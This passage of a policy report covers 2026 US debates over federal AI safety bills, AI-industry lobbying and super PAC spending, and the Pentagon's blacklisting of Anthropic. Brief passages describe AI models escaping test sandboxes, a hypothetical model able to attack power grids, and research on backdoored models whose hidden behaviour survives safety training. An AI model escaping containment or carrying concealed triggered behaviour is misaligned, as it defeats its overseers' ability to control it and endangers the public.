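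Critics also thought the bill was too rigid for a technology changing this quickly. Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding so many state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim found the rigidity indefensible coming from Anthropic, because its co-founder Jack Clark had said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

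Even so, Hashim thought parts of the bill were better than the July FRONTIER Act. The bill had good rules on how companies secure their models, and it addressed failed containment and automated AI research. These are serious improvements, because the Hugging Face break-in was a containment failure and no state law regulates automated research directly.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that these were sensible policies the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after the leak. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded the preemption language was "not precise enough" and suggested future proposals would address some other complaints. Anthropic promised to revise the draft within four days of the leak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic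 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

There is a decent argument for involving a judge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, so the company had reason to fear an official who could shut down a product alone. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than it worried that the government could not enforce rules against everyone. But judicial review can come after an order takes effect. US aviation regulators, for example, can ground an aircraft immediately, and its owner can challenge the order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would have left a dangerous model available during the court proceedings.

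There is little evidence that investors were to blame, although the leak came ten days before Anthropic published its IPO filing. Anthropic had supported the Illinois audits that summer while already preparing to go public, and its dispute with the government is at least as good an explanation for the court procedure.

### Three bills that would keep state laws

Trahan had released a new version of FRONTIER by 20 November. It turned the federal rules into a minimum that states could exceed and added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and published a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act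 on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The table below compares the three bills with Anthropic's October draft. Most details of the bills come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public sponsors | None | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
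| Regulator | Commerce Department | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce |
| Who tests | Evaluators that certify themselves | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must meet | No federal standard | No binding federal standard | Conditions for federal approval | Federal safety standards |
| Who can block it | A court, if Commerce asks | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
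| Limits on pace | None directly | None directly | None directly | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Under MONITOR's proposed licensing system, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think the Trump administration already does roughly this informally. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. Some of the largest developers had volunteered for that, but in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wanted a law that bound all of them.

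Licensing delays useful models along with dangerous ones, and large companies can withstand the delay better than small ones. An administration could also hold up a company it dislikes, a plausible worry after Anthropic's experience over the past year. SAFE AI raises a similar problem because the Secretary can block a release. The sponsors promise strong due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but a company's protection would depend on how quickly it could appeal and to whom.

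All these systems also need enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that relied on private assessors and on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. It concluded that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also argued that with only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That favours SAFE AI's approach, provided Congress funds it.

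SAFE AI is also the most ambitious of the three on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's agents broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the company could not escape liability simply by showing that nobody had told them to. This would give developers a financial reason to contain their models even when no official was watching, but it only helps if the harm is small enough that someone survives to sue and the company can pay the damages.

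The most novel part of SAFE AI would let CAISI require companies to specify and stick to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If companies can pick loose bounds, the rule will have the same weakness as the safety plans that developers write for themselves under SB 53. The rate of growth in capabilities is also hard to measure, since a model may improve a lot at programming and hardly at all at anything else.

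Other members have proposed gentler measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed in September 2025 that the Energy Department test AI systems. The department would have had 360 days to recommend permanent oversight to Congress, with options including licensing and even nationalisation, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI.

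The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE AI became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start only 18 months later. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, companies would not have to meet most of the requirements until January 2029.

### One dangerous model under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. In one test, the model also escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company wants to start using the model for its own AI research this week and to sell it in two months. Assume each proposal is law and fully in force.

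- Anthropic's draft: The company's chosen evaluator assesses the model. If it finds an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, it tells Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce then prepares its own case and goes to court. The company can sell the model in the meantime unless a judge orders otherwise. If the evaluator and Commerce think the danger is real but not imminent, Commerce has no case.
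- Revised FRONTIER: An independent organisation tests the model and reports what it found. There is no binding federal standard for the model to fail, so the outcome depends on whether an official is willing to call it dangerous and block it. If nobody acts, the sale goes ahead, although a state with a stronger law could still intervene.
- MONITOR: The company cannot sell the model without federal approval, and the test results give officials good reason to refuse. If the officials are slow, the company waits. The approval is for release, however, so the company may be able to use the model for its own research straight away.
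- SAFE AI: Government evaluators inside the company test the model before anyone there can put it to work. It has to meet federal standards, and the Secretary can block it. CAISI could also limit how much AI research it does without human oversight. If it escaped again and damaged a utility's systems, the company would be liable.

An important difference among the proposals is whether a company can go ahead when officials hesitate. Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER would let it, MONITOR would make it wait, and SAFE AI would require the model to pass the standards first. SAFE AI would also cover research use, which matters more than sale if the main danger is a model that helps build a more capable successor.

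### What changed between June and December

The federal proposals became stricter, and their sponsors dropped preemption of state laws. The two changes probably had different causes. After incidents that summer in which models broke out of tests, senators were ready to propose a duty of care and a power to block models. But the September Senate draft still included preemption, as did Anthropic's October draft. Trahan's version, which omitted preemption, came out in the weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers in November.

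The election therefore seems to best explain the retreat on preemption, because Democrats no longer had to accept a Republican majority's terms. Other explanations are also plausible. Carson's group and its allies had been pressing Trahan since June, the reaction to Anthropic's draft showed how unpopular preemption had become among safety groups, and California was preparing stricter rules that a federal law would have had to cancel.

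Some Republicans have also begun to support safety measures. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. But few Republicans have backed the new bills. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed FRONTIER in July, while in December Maloy was the only Republican sponsoring any of the three new bills. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan then but had not formally signed on to the revised bill, so the new bills may reflect what Democrats want more than what Congress can pass.

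### What Democratic control may change

Democrats will take over on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then will lapse. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to push through their own bill. By early December, with little time left, Republicans had not done so.

Democratic committee chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, so a bill with broad preemption and weak federal rules will have trouble getting out of committee. They will also be able to subpoena AI companies, which could help them write better rules and would produce evidence even if no bill passes.

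Passing a bill is harder, because Democrats will probably still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever gets through. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture, because its candidates won with little consensus on AI and voters will judge them on results in 2028. There may be some room for bipartisan agreement. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

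Republicans could easily demand preemption again in exchange for those votes. Preemption may also become more valuable to the companies. If California gives itself the power to shut down a model or slow its development, developers will have far more to gain from a single federal law than they do now, when the highest fine under the three existing state laws is $3 million per violation. States and safety groups can hold out for better terms as long as Congress is deadlocked.

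## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies spent more on lobbying and elections in 2025 and 2026 than ever before. Their lobbying spending is modest by Washington standards. Election spending was much larger, and most of it went through two rival networks of super PACs, one favoring light rules and the other stronger safeguards. Neither network has achieved much in Congress so far.

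### What the companies disclose about lobbying

The companies' quarterly reports show that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their federal lobbying much faster than the older companies since 2025:

| Company | 2025 total | Average quarter in 2025 | April–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.6 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $3.3 million | $3.6 million |
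| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $0.7 million | $1.2 million |

The 2025 totals for Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's total and the second-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The other second-quarter figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

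Totals for Alphabet's lobbying spending vary because some of its subsidiaries file separately (Fortune, 2026). Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, put Alphabet's 2025 total at $16.6 million, according to Raw Story.

Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. POGO, a watchdog group, seems to include more spending than the table does, so its total is not comparable. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

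These sums are a small share of federal lobbying. All interests spent a total of $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so even Meta accounted for only about half a percent. Truthout reported that 774 organisations, not just the frontier developers, had lobbyists working on AI that year. Many of them presumably want to use AI rather than build it.

Companies list the subjects they lobbied on in their filings but don't have to state their positions. In the second quarter, Anthropic's subjects included defence procurement and AI in health care, while OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Such lists don't show that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, which became public only through a leak to Politico.

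Federal lobbying reports also leave out state lobbying, most advertising aimed at the public, gifts to nonprofits, and donations to inaugural committees. AI companies and others gave millions of dollars to President Trump's inaugural committee, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic has given $40 million to one advocacy group since February 2026, about 13 times what it spent on lobbying in 2025.

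### How companies can capture regulators

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules or regulators to serve itself at the public's expense. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They named six main channels of influence, and there is newer evidence on several of them:

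- Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials work on, came up in 15 interviews. A nonprofit tied to the industry's largest super PAC has since paid lifestyle influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat, Wired reported in May 2026.
- Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13. Anthropic's draft bill is a recent example.
- Academic capture, the influence companies gain by funding or hiring researchers, came up in 10. Anthropic now runs a fund for research on AI's economic effects.
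- Information management, or controlling what officials get to know, came up in nine. California's officials learn about new models largely from documents that the developers write themselves.
- Cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people they admire, came up in seven.
- Media capture also came up in seven. NPR disclosed that Anthropic is a financial supporter in its own report on AI election money, though it still covered Anthropic's spending at length.

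The counts show what worried these experts, not how often each channel changes a rule. Nvidia's lobbying may have helped change one. Its lobbying budget grew about sevenfold in 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists the White House's reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China among the rewards for big spenders. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also pressed Trump in person, and the administration had its own reasons to want the sales.

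Both sides of the industry face the accusation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulators at the expense of startups. Anthropic (2026) responded to such criticism when it announced its first political donation, saying that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. The three state laws exempt most startups. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft it to suit itself, as the reaction to Anthropic's bill showed.

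### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one national standard that would override state laws. It has an arm for Democrats called Think Big, an arm for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Its founders are Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Public First opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

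The main known donors are below. The figures for Leading the Future run to late April 2026 and come mostly from a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The figures for Public First run to July.

| Network | Donor | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who have invested in OpenAI | $25 million each |
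| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $12.5 million each |
| Leading the Future | Ron Conway, an investor | $500,000 |
| Leading the Future | A company linked to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir | $250,000 |
| Public First | Anthropic | $40 million, to the nonprofit |
| Public First | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million |

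OpenAI itself is not among the donors in the complaint. The complaint also lists $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, but this is probably the same money counted twice. The network had raised only a little over $75 million by July, according to the NPR report *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026).

In January 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million (NOTUS, 2026). Some of the difference may have been pledges or gifts to its affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

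Secrecy is a problem on the other side too. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million by then, so about three quarters of the money came from other sources, most of which the public can't identify.

### The terms on Anthropic's gifts

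When Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift in July, it said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and the press had reported the first gift as election money, for example in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

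Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It had enough money from other donors to do this without using Anthropic's, but a gift restricted to other purposes can still increase election spending indirectly. Suppose a group has $20 million from unrestricted donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for education alone, the group can move its own education budget into elections and spend $20 million there, twice what it had planned, while keeping its promise to the company.

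The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters legally, and the company can truthfully say it did not pay for campaign ads. It would be harder to argue that $40 million made no difference to what Public First's network could spend on candidates, though nobody outside Public First knows whether it did.

### The Fairshake model

Both networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake used its money to punish candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto and to support friendly candidates in both parties. It spent about $200 million in that cycle, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

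Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto, and ads from AI groups often don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune noted that the AI super PACs have bland names and that an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas, never mentioned the technology. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". An AI company can reasonably support candidates from both parties, but voters who saw these ads had little chance of learning what the sponsors wanted.

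### The complaint about Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as their donors. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May 2026 that Think Big and American Mission were hiding the real recipients of their money. Think Big had sent about 97% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent about 95% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on the same day in October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. They had supposedly provided services ranging from television ads to text messages and banking.

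The law lets a super PAC hire a contractor that hires subcontractors. Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies the super PACs paid are not genuine contractors, and that the super PACs must therefore name the firms that did the work. Those names matter because a firm that also works for a candidate could pass campaign plans to the super PAC, which is supposed to be independent of the candidates it helps.

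By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through the two companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. No one has ruled on the complaint, and a ruling may be years away. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. NOTUS reported that, as of May, the commission had had fewer than four for more than a year.

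### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him, partly with ads claiming that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Public First supported him, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million on his behalf.

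Reports of the total range from $21.3 million to $29 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the lowest figure, and the others come from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and NPR's report.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks |
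| Stan | About $23 million | The two networks: about $15 million for Bores and $8.1 million against |
| WYSU | More than $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | AI super PACs: $19 million for Bores and $8 million against |
| WYSU | More than $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

Larsen's money accounts for most of the gap between $23 million and $27 million. The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain because they seem to cover the same groups, though their cut-off dates may differ. In both counts that separate spending for and against Bores, his supporters outspent his attackers, by about 1.9 to one in Stan's figures and 2.4 to one in Rogelberg's.

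Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. The result proves little about the power of AI money. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so Leading the Future's attacks did not keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress. He was also the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On election night he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

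The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin is an ally of Bores, and a candidate with $19 million behind him would probably have risen in the polls anyway. But Leading the Future made him nationally known, and it did not publicly celebrate his defeat.

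Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network had hoped to boast of electing a vocal champion of AI regulation.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan. More than a quarter of that went to the New York primary. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 26 October.

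The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Republicans were losing all over the country, so an AI group's support may have made no difference.

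Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI. That is plausible, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network may also have wanted to save its money, since a large unspent fund can worry legislators as much as, or perhaps more than, a losing ad campaign.

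AI money also went into state races, including support for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new group with links to the industry ran a burst of ads in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. Delaware's attorney general helps oversee the OpenAI Foundation, so a fairly cheap state race could matter more to OpenAI than most seats in Congress.

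### What voters think about AI and data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes were in places where people were already fighting over a project or a ban, so they are not a sample of the country. The polls point the same way, though:

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2026 | Americans | Building AI data centres in their local area | 70% opposed |
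| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said they do |
| Poll cited by Anthropic, February 2026 | Americans | Government regulation of AI | 69% said government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI" |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | More than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | Candidates with support from an AI super PAC | About three quarters were less likely to support them |
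| Blue Rose Research, 2026 | More than 6,000 people | The importance of 39 issues | AI ranked 29th, after the largest rise of any issue |

The Data for Progress result probably overstates the effect on elections. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher regulation, paid for the poll. Respondents also answered a question about a single fact, while voters weigh a candidate's party and many other factors, and may never find out who paid for an ad.

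The Blue Rose result helps explain how AI can be unpopular and still decide few races. Most people have a view about it but care more about other things. Data centres are different because they affect people where they live. The people Gallup surveyed mostly objected to the effects on the environment and their quality of life, so a vote against a local data centre doesn't show support for audits of frontier models. Such votes can still constrain the developers, which have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing that depends on new data centres.

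### What the money bought

The networks won most of their primaries, but most of the candidates they backed were favourites. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the Bores race. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, looked at AI and crypto super PACs together and found that they won the races their candidates were already expected to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

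In the primaries, AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their money went to the losing side, according to White's tracker (*Election results*). They seem to have done worst in some of the races where they spent most. In Illinois, where they put millions into Democratic primaries in March, they "lost often", according to an AP report in Fortune (2026).

Spending on a candidate who is sure to win may still benefit the donor. A new member of Congress may take a donor's call, or ask the donor's experts for help with a bill. Michael Beckel of Issue One told NPR that the money shapes who is involved when Congress writes legislation. This influence would be hard for outsiders to see, and it could be worth more to a company than one extra seat.

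There is no clear case of either network's money changing a vote in Congress. Leading the Future wanted a national standard that overrode state laws, but by December all three main bills would have kept the stronger state laws. Public First wanted binding federal safeguards and did not get them. Congress did not act, which suits companies that prefer no rules, but most bills fail even without outside opposition.

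Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody hears about it when a legislator quietly decides against sponsoring a safety bill. White told NPR that a major aim of the super PACs was to warn other candidates, and that whichever side won would use its victories as a threat. Legislators who have acted publicly do not seem very frightened. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who defied the White House over his AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state Senate seat in June. Members of Congress proposed stricter AI bills after the New York race than before it. But very few Republicans have sponsored those bills, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is fear of super PACs, loyalty to Trump or sincere opposition to regulation.

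Fairshake probably had an easier job because few voters had strong opinions about crypto regulation, so a politician could give way without losing many votes. AI is more visible and less popular, and a candidate attacked by AI investors can now campaign against them. This weakens the threat of their spending in public races, though it may still work on legislators who would rather avoid an expensive primary.

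## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

A government can also set terms for AI companies as a large customer, without passing a law. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to cut Anthropic off from military work and from every company that does military work. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate ban on Claude in Pentagon work, which was still in force in late November.

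### How the negotiations broke down

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded the two disputed uses.

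In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. For three months, Dario Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

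Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

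The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth signed the formal designation papers on 3 March.

### What each side feared

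Anthropic argued that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons, because a developer knows better than its customers how its model fails. Congress and the courts normally decide how far the government may watch its own citizens, though a company can still decline to help.

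The military's case doesn't depend on wanting to do either of these things. It needs to know in advance that its equipment will work, and it had several reasons to worry about Claude:

- Anthropic could add conditions later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).
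- Exceptions might take a phone call. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to ask them in real time before crossing one of the limits. A commander under attack may not have time.
- Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model. Lawyers can argue about a contract after a battle, but a model that refuses a task has already failed the person who needed it.
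- The next version may behave differently. Justice Department lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, Huamani (2026) reported for the AP.

The last worry has some scientific support. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to behave well until a particular cue appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

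Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later his sworn statement discussed only the risk from updates. That risk is real, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

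### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth issued two supply-chain risk designations, each under a different law. Congress passed the older law mainly to guard against foreign spies and hidden malicious code. The table compares the two designations.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defence law of the 2011 budget year | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
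| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of harm | Sabotage or other subversion of national security systems | Sabotage, data theft or other manipulation of information technology |
| Required finding | The exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
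| Where the supplier can sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. Suppliers have 60 days to file after the government notifies them, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The older law doesn't limit challenges to that court, so Anthropic could contest its designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, before a trial judge in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March. Anthropic had to win both, because a Pentagon victory in either would keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

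### The injunction and the refused stay

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. Duncan reports in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk* that she found nothing in the law to support what she called the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. But her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch to other AI companies by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

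On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They found that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon buys AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

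The judges probably understated what Anthropic stood to lose, which the company estimated at billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the government's measures took effect. But they had a point about their own role. Lin's injunction mostly stopped the government from punishing Anthropic outside its normal buying decisions, whereas suspending the second designation would have let Claude back into the supply chain for military systems in wartime, before any court had fully examined the evidence.

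MeriTalk reported that the two orders together kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies use it. Defence contractors could use it for anything except Pentagon work.

### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin made her ruling final in a 59-page decision on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

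Much of the evidence came from the government. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the government's records until the dispute became public.

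The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and would have done so even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without seeing a danger. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

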